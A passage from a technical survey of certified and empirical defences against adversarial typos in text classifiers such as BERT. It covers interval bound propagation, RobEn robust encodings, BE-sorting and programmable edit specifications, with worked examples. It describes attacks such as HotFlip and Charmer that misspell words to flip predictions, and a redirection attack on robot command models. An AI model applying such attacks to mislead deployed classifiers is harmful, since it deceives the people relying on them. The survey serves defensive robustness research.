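| Random typos in the training data | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| After the Deadline, a spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recognizer, pass-through | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recognizer, background model | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recognizer, neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

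The neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text in a second task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. Accuracy fell from 89.0% to 84.0% because the neutral word also replaced correctly spelled names.

The design comes close to certifying the classifier against inner swaps. Rearranging a word's inner letters leaves the recognizer's input unchanged, so with the neutral back-off the classifier should receive the same text however many swaps the attacker makes. BERT's accuracy stayed at 88.3% with no swap, one swap or two. Two of the other classifiers lost 0.1 or 0.2 points under two swaps, which this argument does not explain. The argument does not cover insertions, deletions and substitutions, because they change the letter counts.

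### Known attacks and adversarial training

A good score against one attack is weak evidence that a model will withstand another. The 75.0% in the table applies to a single inner edit in a longer word, and when Jones and colleagues allowed a typo in every word, even a simple greedy attack defeated the corrector. Attack methods also improve, as the exhaustive checks in the previous section showed for HotFlip, and newer searches such as Charmer find harmful edits more reliably.

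Adversarial training aims to make models resist attacks by adding successful ones to the training data. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) distinguishes a white-box form, which builds the attack into the loss of a specific model, from a black-box form, which trains a general-purpose model on adversarial samples. For images, the standard white-box method adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back within the permitted limit and repeats. Each step produces a valid image, but text has no such small steps because no character lies a tenth of the way from "d" to "P". HotFlip estimates the effect of a whole substitution from derivatives, which describe the effect of tiny changes, so its estimate may be wrong.

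Adding noise to the numerical vectors that represent characters avoids this difficulty, but the altered vectors may not correspond to any text. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that training on such vectors lowered HotFlip's success rate only from 98.16% to 87.43%. Training on real substitutions chosen by HotFlip lowered it to 69.32%. The team attributed the remaining vulnerability mainly to a weaker search during training. To save time, they had applied all the substitutions at once after a single backward pass, whereas the test attack recalculated its estimates as it went. They also left out insertions and deletions, which took much longer to generate.

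Subword models add another obstacle, because a typo can change both the tokens and their number. Jones and colleagues therefore consider the gradient method used for images incompatible with subword tokenization. Pruthi and colleagues avoided gradients and repeatedly retrained BERT on altered reviews that it had misclassified. BERT learned to classify the training examples well, but at test time the attacker could misspell words that had not come up in training, and one edit still reduced its accuracy to 47.0%.

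## Interval bounds for character substitutions, 2019

In 2019, two teams trained text classifiers against a calculated bound on the worst case, which also covers strings that no search has tried. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) dealt with typos and synonyms, and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) dealt with replacing words with similar ones. (Po-Sen Huang of DeepMind, cited here, is not the first author of *RS-Del*.) Both teams used interval bound propagation, which *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) had made practical for training image classifiers.

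### Pushing intervals through a network

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, and the last layer produces one score for each class. Interval bound propagation starts with a lower and an upper limit for every input number. It uses these to calculate limits for every number in the next layer, and repeats this until it has limits for the class scores. No input within the starting limits can produce a value outside the calculated limits.

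A typical layer first applies an affine map, y = Wx + b, which multiplies the inputs x by weights W and adds constants b. To make an output as small as possible, we take the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. Let W⁺ be the weights with all negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the weights with all positive entries set to zero. If the inputs lie between l and u, the outputs lie between

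W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The layer then applies an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so an interval from l to u becomes the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.5. The table shows how the intervals change from the inputs through one hidden layer to the scores for classes A and B.

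| Quantity | Original value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| h₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| h₂ = −x₁ + 2x₂ | 0 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| a₁ = ReLU(h₁) | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| a₂ = ReLU(h₂) | 0 | 0 to 1.5 |
| score A = 2a₁ + a₂ | 6 | 4 to 9.5 |
| score B = a₁ + 2a₂ | 3 | 2 to 7 |

For h₂, the weight of x₁ is negative, so the lower limit is −2.5 + 2 × 0.5 = −1.5 and the upper limit is −1.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 1.5.

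The network predicts A. The simplest test certifies this prediction if A's lower limit is above B's upper limit, and it fails here because 4 is less than 7. But the two scores cannot reach these limits together, since both depend on a₁ and a₂. Gowal and colleagues therefore subtract the scores before applying the intervals. The difference A − B equals a₁ − a₂, which is at least 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so A always scores higher than B and the prediction is certified.

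The true minimum of the difference is 1.5. The bound is lower because it combines a₁ = 2, which requires x₂ = 0.5, with a₂ = 1.5, which requires x₂ = 1.5. The intervals do not capture the fact that a₁ and a₂ depend on the same x₂. If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.7, the bound drops to −0.5 and the method is inconclusive, although the difference never falls below 0.9.

Tighter methods keep some of the relations between numbers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares intervals with a convex relaxation at a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative, such as h₂ above. Intervals include every combination of input and output within their limits, whereas the relaxation includes only the smallest convex region around the combinations that can occur. Intervals are faster, requiring about as much computation as running the network twice.

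### Why a box around the text is too large

A character-level network represents each character by an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training, and represents a text by the sequence of its characters' embeddings. The obvious way to apply intervals to typos is to find the smallest and largest value that each number can take at each position. These ranges define a box that contains the embeddings of all the permitted texts.

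Interval bounds discard the limit on the number of typos. An attacker allowed one substitution can make it anywhere, so the interval at every position must include that position's replacements. Together, the intervals form a box that includes texts in which every character has changed. In a text of 205 letters with one permitted replacement each, one substitution allows 206 strings, including the original, but the box contains all 2²⁰⁵, or about 5 × 10⁶¹. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that if any character may replace any other, the box contains every text of the same length. A certificate would require the classifier to give all of them the same label.

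Boxes suit the threat model of Jia and colleagues better, because their attacker may replace every word of a text at once, each with one of a few similar words. The median review in IMDB, the collection of long film reviews they used, has 10³¹ permitted versions. The box around a word's substitutes still contains points that correspond to no word. The team reduced this excess by training an extra layer to rearrange the word embeddings so that each set of substitutes fills its box better. Their models reached 75% accuracy under attack on IMDB, compared with 8% after normal training and 35% after training on randomly substituted words.

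### The simplex construction

Huang and colleagues replaced the box with a shape that depends on the number of substitutions. They embed the original text and every text one substitution away, then take the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. They call this region a simplex, the general name for shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra.

To cover up to δ substitutions, they stretch the region away from the original text by a factor of δ. If x₀ is the embedding of the original and pₘ the embedding of one of its altered versions, the corresponding corner moves to

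vₘ = x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀).

For example, let a two-letter string have the embedding (3, 1), with one number per letter. Replacing the first letter gives (4, 1), and replacing the second gives (3, 3). For δ = 1, the region is the triangle with these three points as corners. A box would also include (4, 3), the embedding with both letters replaced, but the triangle does not. For δ = 2, the last two corners move to (5, 1) and (3, 5), and the triangle now includes (4, 3), which is halfway between them.

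The same reasoning works for any δ. Substitutions at different positions change different parts of the embedding, so their effects add up, and a text with δ substitutions is the average of δ stretched corners. If a text has fewer substitutions, the original text fills the remaining places in the average. The region also contains points that match no text, including the stretched corners themselves. Because of these extra points, a proof may fail even when the model is robust to every allowed substitution, but a proof that succeeds is still valid.

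Over a convex hull, each output of an affine map is largest and smallest at corners, and a non-decreasing activation function preserves this order. To bound the first layer's outputs over the region, it is therefore enough to run each corner through the layer and record the smallest and largest value of each output. The remaining layers use these values as their input intervals and follow the ordinary rules.

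The number of corners does not depend on δ, so for the longest SST-2 sentence, the first layer processes 206 corners whether the attacker may make one substitution or three. Exhaustively checking up to three substitutions takes 1,436,026 runs of the whole network. Huang and colleagues report that their method takes as much computation as two forward passes, but this figure excludes the repeated work in the first layer.

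### Training against the bound

Intervals prove little about a network that has had only ordinary training, because its limits grow too wide. Gowal and colleagues found that a network can learn weights that keep them narrow. Their training method calculates a set of worst-case scores, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. It then minimizes

κ × (loss on the original scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores),

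where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example above, the original scores of 6 and 3 give a loss of 0.05 if A is correct. The worst-case scores of 4 and 7 give 3.05. With κ = 0.25, the combined loss is 2.30, nearly all of it from the worst case, so training mainly pushes the two limits apart in the right direction.

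Starting with the full worst case makes training unstable, so Huang and colleagues began with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and steadily lowered it to 0.25. Gowal and colleagues also had to start with no perturbation and enlarge it gradually, and Jia and colleagues did the same with their boxes.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds to cut the best verified error rate from 3.67% to 2.23% when an attacker could change every pixel by up to a tenth of its full range. Before these results, researchers had generally expected good certificates to require bounds that were tighter and took more computation. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods are built around interval bounds.

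### Typos in film reviews and news articles

Huang and colleagues tested small character-level classifiers on SST-2 (which they call SST) and AG-News. The attacker could replace letters with letters from neighbouring keys, but each letter had only one permitted replacement. In each classifier, one convolutional layer compared 100 learned patterns with every stretch of five characters (ten for AG-News), a pooling step averaged the results over the text, and a linear layer turned the averages into scores. The AG-News model had two more layers of 100 units before the scores.

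The team compared training against the bound with three alternatives: normal training, training on random typos, and adversarial training with HotFlip. The table gives percentages for up to three substitutions on SST-2 and two on AG-News. The team measured robust accuracy by exhaustive checking, which was feasible only up to these limits.

| Training | SST-2 clean | SST-2 HotFlip | SST-2 robust | AG-News clean | AG-News HotFlip | AG-News robust |
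|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| Random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| Interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

On SST-2, adversarial training looked slightly better than interval training under the HotFlip attack, but its robust accuracy was 47.3 points lower. Exhaustive checking found harmful typos that HotFlip had missed. For example, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" turned a negative prediction positive. That sentence has only 26 letters and 2,951 altered versions.

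Interval training lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points on SST-2 and 1.9 on AG-News. It helped less when the perturbation set was small. In a word-level experiment on SST-2, an attacker could replace up to three words with synonyms, which gave each text at most 5,136 versions. Interval training reached 76.5% robust accuracy in that experiment, compared with 74.6% for adversarial training.

The robust accuracies in the table are upper limits on what the intervals could have certified. Huang and colleagues plot the certified accuracies and describe them as very close to the exhaustive results for the interval-trained AG-News model. The intervals also certified a sizable number of SST-2 texts for up to six substitutions, far too many to check exhaustively. For models trained in other ways, the intervals failed to certify most inputs.

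The team suspected that the simplex was too large for those models because permitted replacements could have very different embeddings. They tested this at word level with embeddings that place synonyms close together. The number of texts that the intervals could certify rose by up to 33.2%, even for a model without interval training, while clean accuracy fell slightly.

### Insertions, larger alphabets and deeper networks

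The construction needs all altered texts to have the same length, since a convex hull can only combine points with the same number of coordinates. It therefore covers substitutions but not insertions or deletions. Zhang and colleagues extended it to other transformations that preserve length, such as swaps, but training on SST-2 against this bound alone gave only 58.8% clean accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues later adapted interval bounds to insertions and deletions, but only for a single edit.

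The certificates also cover only one replacement for each letter, although most keys have several neighbours. A certificate that covers "sern" as a misspelling of "seen" does not cover "sewn", even though "w" is also next to "e". Allowing any substitution in the 100-character text counted earlier would add 2,600 corners instead of at most 100, and training has to run every corner through the first layer each time it uses the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues judged interval training impractical for the still larger sets that all single edits produce.

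Depth is harder to overcome, because each layer can widen the intervals. Suppose every layer replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference, with constants added to keep the results positive so that ReLU changes nothing. Apart from those constants, two such layers turn x₁ and x₂ into 2x₁ and 2x₂. Each number's true range doubles, but its interval becomes four times as wide as it was at the start, because the method treats the sum and the difference as independent. After ten layers, the intervals are 32 times as wide as the true ranges.

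Training against the bound can partly limit the growth of the intervals. Gowal and colleagues trained a deeper network on small versions of ImageNet photographs with 1,000 classes and certified about 6% of test images, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Jia and colleagues derived interval rules for recurrent networks and for attention, a mechanism that weighs words against one another, so the method can in principle be applied to models with these components. But *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for word substitutions on BERT, because the intervals grew exponentially with depth and became too loose.

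## Robust encodings that give a word and its typos one token, 2020

Interval bounds become too loose on a network as deep as BERT, and they cannot handle a tokenizer that splits different misspellings of a word into different numbers of tokens. Jones and colleagues avoided both problems with RobEn (short for robust encodings), which leaves the network unchanged and rewrites the text before the classifier receives it, so that most misspellings of a sentence become the same input.

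### A fixed encoding and any classifier

A RobEn system combines an encoding function α, which turns a sentence x into a code α(x), with a classifier g, which predicts a label from that code, so the system computes f(x) = g(α(x)). The team builds α once, then trains g in the ordinary way on encoded texts, without artificial typos or a worst-case loss. A new task needs a new g but uses the same α.

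To certify a prediction, one lists every code that the permitted misspellings of x can produce and runs g on each. If g gives every code the same label, no permitted typo can change the prediction. Otherwise, some permitted misspelling does change it, so the check is exact. It works for any classifier because it only requires running g.

RobEn encodes each word separately, so the number of possible codes for a sentence is the product of the numbers for its words. If two words of a ten-word sentence have two possible tokens each and the other eight have one, the sentence has four possible codes, however many misspellings it has. Jones and colleagues counted any input with more than 10,000 possible codes as a failure, but only 0.009% of their test inputs exceeded that limit.

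### Stability and fidelity

Jones and colleagues describe two competing goals for an encoding. Stability means that a text and its misspellings map to few distinct codes, and fidelity means that a classifier can still do its job with the codes. For example, giving every sentence the same code makes any classifier perfectly robust but useless, while an encoding that leaves sentences unchanged preserves all the information but gives no protection.

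They sort a vocabulary of common words into clusters and give all the words in a cluster the same token. Let ρ(w) be the frequency of word w as a share of all occurrences of vocabulary words, and let T(w) be the set of tokens that w and its permitted typos can receive. The stability of a clustering is

Stab = −Σ ρ(w) |T(w)|,

where |T(w)| is the number of tokens in the set and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The highest possible value is −1, which requires every word to keep a single token under all its typos.

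Fidelity is harder to define because it depends on the task. If the task is to tell odd numbers from even ones, 2 and 6 can share a code. If the task is to find the remainder after division by 3, they cannot. Since α has to serve tasks that nobody has specified in advance, the team penalizes any sharing of tokens between different words. They represent each word by a vector v(w) with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. The vector μ(w) is the average over all words in w's cluster, weighted by their frequencies. Then

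Fid = −Σ ρ(w) ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The highest value is 0, when every word has a token of its own.

For a cluster of two words with frequencies a and b, the penalty is 2ab/(a+b). This is less than twice the frequency of the rarer word, so the penalty is small for merging a common word with a rare one and large for merging two common words. The weighting reflects what happens in training. If "at" and "abet" share a token, nearly all the training sentences containing that token have "at", so the classifier learns to treat the token as "at" and does worse only on the few sentences with "abet".

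### Clustering five words

Jones and colleagues illustrate the method with "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt". If each word may contain one typo but keeps its outer letters, five pairs of these words have a typo in common:

| Words | A shared typo |
|---|---|
| at, aunt | aut |
| at, abet | aet |
| aunt, abet | abnt |
| abet, about | abot |
| about, abrupt | abrut |

A typo shared by several words can receive only one token. RobEn gives it the token of the most frequent vocabulary word it could have come from, so "aut" is treated as "at". Typos of frequent words therefore keep the word's own token, while typos of rare words may receive another word's token. If each of the five words had its own token, every typo of "at" would receive the token for "at", while a typo of "abet" could receive the token for "abet", "at", "aunt" or "about".

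The simpler of the team's two clusterings, called connected components, puts any two words that share a typo in the same cluster, so words linked by a chain of shared typos also end up together. All five words fall into one cluster because "at" shares a typo with "abet", "abet" with "about", and "about" with "abrupt". Every word in the vocabulary then has exactly one token, and stability reaches its maximum of −1. But the classifier can no longer distinguish "at" from "about", even though both words are very common and they share no typo.

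Agglomerative clustering instead seeks a high value of

Φ = γ Fid + (1 − γ) Stab,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of fidelity. Every word starts in its own cluster. At each step, the algorithm merges the two clusters whose union raises Φ most, considering only clusters linked by a shared typo, and it stops when no merger would raise Φ. (The paper speaks in places of minimizing Φ, but both terms are penalties with a minus sign, so higher values are better.)

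Suppose "at" accounts for 60% of the occurrences of these five words, "about" for 30%, "aunt" for 6%, and "abet" and "abrupt" for 2% each. With γ = 0.3, the value the team used, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It merges "at" and "aunt". The number of possible tokens falls from two to one for "aunt" and from four to three for "abet", which raises stability by 0.08. Fidelity falls by 0.109, so Φ changes by 0.7 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.109 = +0.023.
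2. It adds "abet" to this cluster, which raises Φ by 0.003.
3. It merges "about" and "abrupt", which also raises Φ by 0.003.
4. It stops, because merging the two remaining clusters would lower Φ by 0.095. Stability would gain only 0.02, since "abet" is the only word with typos in both clusters, and fidelity would lose 0.363.

| Clustering | Stab | Fid | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word alone | −1.14 | 0 | −0.798 |
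| at, aunt, abet / about, abrupt | −1.02 | −0.182 | −0.769 |
| All five together | −1.00 | −0.546 | −0.864 |

When the encoding is used with BERT, each cluster's token is its most frequent word, so that BERT can use what it learned from ordinary text. In this tiny vocabulary, "abrupt aunt" would become "about at". "Aunt" and "abet" have 130 permitted versions each, so a text consisting of both has 16,900 versions, which the chosen clustering reduces to two codes.

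A string that is neither a vocabulary word nor a permitted typo of one receives an "unknown" token. For BERT, this is the placeholder used for hidden words in its original training. These strings make both clusterings less stable. With the five-word vocabulary, for example, "adept" is unknown, but its misspelling "adet" is also a typo of "abet", so it receives the token for "abet".

### Results on six tasks

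Jones and colleagues tested RobEn with BERT on SST-2 and five other tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The model must judge whether two texts have the same meaning in MRPC and QQP, whether one text follows from another in MNLI and RTE, and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question in QNLI. The vocabulary held the 100,000 most frequent words in a large corpus of American English that also had entries in a standard set of word vectors. The attacker could put one inner typo in every word.

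The exact check is not feasible for ordinary BERT or for the spelling corrector of Pruthi and colleagues, so the team attacked these systems with a search that tried only a few typos per word. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the RobEn results use agglomerative clustering.

| Task | BERT, clean | BERT, attack | Corrector, clean | Corrector, attack | RobEn, clean | RobEn, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
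| SST-2 | 93.8 | 8.7 | 89.6 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| MRPC | 87.7 | 10.0 | 80.9 | 30.1 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 17.4 | 87.6 | 52.0 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 0.7 | 75.9 | 23.0 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 0.7 | 80.5 | 32.3 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| RTE | 71.1 | 1.8 | 54.9 | 21.3 | 59.2 | 49.8 |
| Average | 86.2 | 6.6 | 78.2 | 35.3 | 76.1 | 71.3 |

Adding four randomly misspelled copies of each text to BERT's training data raised its average accuracy under attack to only 12.2%. The corrector's 53.2% on SST-2 was below the 75.0% that Pruthi and colleagues had measured with a single typo per review. RobEn's robust accuracy of 80.7% is higher than both, even though it covers every misspelling in a set that includes all those single typos. It also exceeds the 79.8% clean accuracy of the normally trained character-level network in the interval experiments, mostly because BERT is a much stronger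 classifier and RobEn can use it unchanged.

With agglomerative clusters, 66% of SST-2 inputs and 25% of RTE inputs keep the same encoding under every permitted typo, so no such typo can change any classifier's prediction on them. Clustering by connected components raises these shares to 87% and 40%. It gives each vocabulary word and its typos a single token, so the remaining 60% of RTE inputs must contain strings from outside the vocabulary, such as rare names.

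Connected components also gave lower average accuracy, with 72.7% clean and 70.0% robust. On average, then, the agglomerative clusters gained more from their higher fidelity than they lost from their lower stability, although connected components had higher robust accuracy on QQP, 82.2% against 81.4%. On SST-2, raising γ increased clean accuracy but widened the gap between clean and robust accuracy, so robust accuracy rose at first and then fell. The team chose 0.3 because it gave the best robust accuracy on SST-2's validation data. They used the same clusters for all six tasks, so another value might suit some of the other tasks better.

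Because the check is exact, the team could also measure how many words an attacker must alter to lower accuracy as far as possible. On every task, altering at most four words per text was enough, so limiting the attacker to four words would not have improved the guarantee.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Compared with ordinary BERT, RobEn loses 10.1 points of clean accuracy on average. The loss is 10.7 points on SST-2, about 12 on QNLI and RTE, and 15.5 on MNLI. It is smallest on the two paraphrase tasks, MRPC (3.9) and QQP (6.3), possibly because a word shared by both texts still matches itself after encoding, while deciding whether one sentence follows from another depends more on their exact words.

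On RTE, RobEn's robust accuracy is 49.8%, so its guarantee has no practical value. The task has two possible answers, and a program that always gave the more common one would be right at least half the time, regardless of typos.

A spelling corrector also lowers accuracy on clean text. RobEn's average clean accuracy is only 2.1 points below BERT's with the corrector, and RobEn does better on MRPC and RTE. Someone who has already decided to put a typo defence in front of BERT therefore gives up little more clean accuracy to get RobEn's guarantee.

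Much of RobEn's loss comes from encoding each word without regard to its neighbours. A reader can tell that "aut" in "my aut came to dinner" means "aunt", but in the example above RobEn would turn it into "at". Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect corrector would be just as stable as their clusters and would preserve more information. But real correctors make mistakes, and when the correction of one word depends on the others, a typo in one place can change the output elsewhere. Combining the codes for each word then no longer gives all the codes for the sentence, and finding them could again require trying every misspelling. The team considered stable encodings that use context a promising direction for further work.

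### Reordered inner letters

RobEn loses less accuracy when the attacker can only rearrange the inner letters of each word, in any order. Such an attack doesn't change a word's first letter, last letter or alphabetically sorted inner letters. Jones and colleagues clustered both known and unknown words by these three features, so every rearranged version of a text gets the same code, and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. Accuracy averaged 81.4% over the six tasks, 4.8 points below ordinary BERT's clean accuracy of 86.2%. On SST-2, the gap was 0.6 points. A search for harmful rearrangements reduced ordinary BERT's average accuracy to 15.7%.

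In 2021, Sperduti and colleagues proposed BE-sorting (for "beginning" and "end"), which keeps a word's first and last letters in place, sorts the letters between them alphabetically, and uses the result as the token. "Embedding" becomes "ebddeimng", as does every version of it with reordered inner letters. The semi-character word recognizer had used almost the same representation in 2016, but as input to a network that predicted the intended word. According to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, word vectors trained on BE-sorted text performed almost as well as vectors trained on normal text across 17 tests. BE-sorting needs no vocabulary, and if a deterministic classifier takes only the sorted words as input, rearranging inner letters provably cannot change its output. This guarantee does not cover insertions, deletions or substitutions.

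*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) investigated why so little is lost. Of the 1,094,782 distinct words in the British National Corpus, only 1,372, or about 0.12%, have the same sorted form as another word. The problem is larger than this figure suggests, because some of these words are very common, such as "from" and "form" or "there" and "three". The 1,372 words occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, which is one word in 40 in a corpus of roughly 100 million words.

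The intended word is usually clear from context. Sperduti and Moreo hid these words in about 2.55 million sentences and had BERT score the candidates for each gap. The correct word scored highest in 96.58% of cases. The rest of each sentence was spelled normally, so the test does not measure how well BERT would do if every word were scrambled. Sperduti and Moreo also trained small versions of BERT from scratch on normal and on sorted Wikipedia text, and report that sorting reduced performance less than they had expected.

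### Edits outside the rules

RobEn's certificates cover only the typos its clusters were built to handle. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested it against typos outside this set. They trained BERT on RobEn's agglomerative clusters, reaching 83.94% clean accuracy on SST-2, and attacked it with Charmer, which repeatedly finds the most promising positions in a text and makes the most damaging single edit among them. Charmer could make up to ten edits and at first followed five rules based on earlier work, which the researchers then dropped one at a time. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified reviews for which the attack succeeded.

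| Rule dropped | Spelling corrector | RobEn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| No edits to words of fewer than four characters | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| At most one edit per word | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| Last letter fixed | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| First letter fixed | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| All five | 100.00 | 100.00 |

When the edits are permitted typos, the test supports the original results. The exact figures of Jones and colleagues imply that such typos can change the prediction for 2.9% of the SST-2 reviews that their system classifies correctly, and Charmer, which was allowed fewer edits, succeeded on 0.96%. The successes in the lower rows do not contradict any certificate, because those edits lie outside the perturbation set, but they show that RobEn offers little protection against such edits. Changing the first letter of a word or inserting a digit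 often produces a string that is not a permitted typo of any vocabulary word. RobEn then replaces the string with the "unknown" token, so a single edit can remove an informative word from the text. The edit can also produce a different vocabulary word.

One could build new clusters for a larger set of typos, but many more words would then share typos. If the outer letters could change, "cat", "bat" and "hat" could all become "at", and "not" and "now" could both become "no". Connected components would merge a large share of the short words in English, and agglomerative clustering would lose either stability or fidelity. Keeping the outer letters fixed therefore helps limit these losses.

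Edits to spaces pose a different problem because RobEn splits the text at spaces before encoding it, so "not bad" is two tokens and "notbad" is one. No clustering of single words can give the two texts the same code unless the encoding leaves words out. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that real attacks insert and delete spaces, and they consider it unrealistic to exclude such edits.

The Charmer paper presents adversarial training as the more promising approach. Training BERT on Charmer's edits reduced the success rate of a single unrestricted edit on SST-2 from 64.02% to 20.34%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 92.43% to 87.20%. This defence covers far more kinds of edit than RobEn and loses less clean accuracy, but it has no guarantee, since 20.34% is the success rate of only one attack.

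### Related encodings up to 2026

Later encodings for misspelled text mostly aim for similar codes rather than identical ones. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes a 2021 method by Sankar and colleagues that derives a short binary code from the letter groups in a word, so a word and its misspelling often get similar codes. Other researchers render the text as an image and give the model the pixels, which helps mainly when an attacker substitutes characters that look alike. Similar inputs often lead to the same prediction, but this isn't guaranteed without a bound on how the classifier responds to small differences.

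Giving many words one code has been used more often against synonym attacks than against typos. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) gives each word the code of its closest synonym that already has one, using word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models using synonym clusters and randomly altered copies of the input. The clusters raised certified accuracy, especially on long texts such as AG-News articles, but the certificate covers word replacements, not typos.

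A defence for robots applies the idea to whole sentences. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and a typed command into movements. The strongest text-cleaning defence in that study replaces each command with the closest match from a finite list of validated ones. The robot then receives only validated commands, but it cannot carry out a legitimate command that is missing from the list. A typo in the name of a destination can also make the wrong command the closest match, which the robot then carries out.

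## Certifying programmable string transformations, 2020–2021

RobEn needs new clusters whenever the list of permitted typos changes, and the interval bounds of Po-Sen Huang's team cover only substitutions. Yuhao Zhang, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted methods that take the list of permitted edits as an input. In 2020 they published a small language for writing such lists and a training method called A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training). In 2021 they published ARC (abstract recursive certification), which proves robustness for networks that read a text one symbol at a time. Both methods use abstract interpretation, a technique for checking computer programs.

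### Computing with a larger, simpler set

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a way to reason about a program's behaviour without running it. A program often has too many possible inputs to try them all. Abstract interpretation instead starts with a simpler set that contains all the inputs, then calculates, for each step of the program, a simple set that contains every value the step could produce.

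Suppose x can be 1, 3 or 10, and a program divides by 2x + 1. An interval analysis represents these three values by the interval from 1 to 10. Then 2x + 1 lies between 3 and 21, so the program never divides by zero. If the program divides by x − 4 instead, the interval for the divisor runs from −3 to 6. This includes zero, so the analysis cannot rule out an error, although none of the three inputs causes one. The extra values in the interval can cause false alarms like this, but they cannot make the analysis certify an unsafe program as safe.

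When two paths through a program meet, the analysis needs one set that contains the possible values from both. The join of two intervals is the smallest interval that contains them. The join of 1 to 2 and 10 to 12 is 1 to 12, which also includes the numbers between 2 and 10.

Interval bound propagation is abstract interpretation applied to a neural network, with the layers as program steps. In his dissertation, *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software*, Zhang (2024) also applies abstract interpretation to the code that defines a network, to find operations that could produce infinite or undefined numbers.

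### A language for permitted edits

A transformation in the language of Zhang and colleagues is a pair (φ, f). The match predicate φ determines which stretches of text the transformation may change. In practice it is a regular expression, a search pattern of the kind that many text editors support. The function f gives the set of strings that may replace a matching stretch. A specification

S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}

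lists the transformations and the largest number of times each may apply. To alter a text, an attacker chooses matching stretches of the original that do not overlap, at most δᵢ of them for Tᵢ, and replaces them all at once.

A deletion, an insertion and a swap look like this:

| Transformation | φ matches | f returns |
|---|---|---|
| delete | any letter x | the empty string |
| double | any letter x | xx |
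| swap | any two neighbouring letters xy | yx |

With the specification {(delete, 1), (double, 1), (swap, 1)}, "cat" has 19 versions:

- no edit: cat
- a deletion: at, ct, ca
- a doubled letter: ccat, caat, catt
- a swap: act, cta
- a deletion and a doubled letter: aat, att, cct, ctt, cca, caa
- a deletion and a swap: ac, ta
- a doubled letter and a swap: actt, ccta

All three edits together would need four letters. The ban on overlaps also rules out "aact", which would require swapping "c" and "a" and then doubling the "a".

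The symbols can also be words. A transformation that deletes common words such as "are" and "at", applied up to twice, can turn "They are at school" into "They at school", "They are school" or "They school".

Each transformation has its own budget, so a specification usually differs from an edit ball. The specification above allows a deletion and a doubled letter in the same word, but not two deletions. Edits can share a budget if a single transformation covers them all. Let φ match any character x, and let f return the empty string, every other character, and x followed by any character. With δ = 1, this gives every string within Levenshtein distance 1 except those with a new character at the beginning. Raising δ to 2 does not give the full ball of radius 2, because the ban on overlaps means the attacker cannot insert two characters in the same gap.

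Precise specifications also make results easier to compare. Two studies may both report results for "typos" but test different edits. *perturber* (2026), a software library with 68 named text changes, is meant to address this problem.

### A3T: search for some edits, bounds for others

Adversarial training needs the largest loss that any permitted string can cause. A search such as HotFlip may underestimate this loss, and interval propagation may greatly overestimate it. Interval bounds had worked well for substitutions, while a search can handle any kind of edit. A3T therefore divides the specification into two parts and treats them differently:

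1. It searches the first part for harmful strings and keeps the best two it finds.
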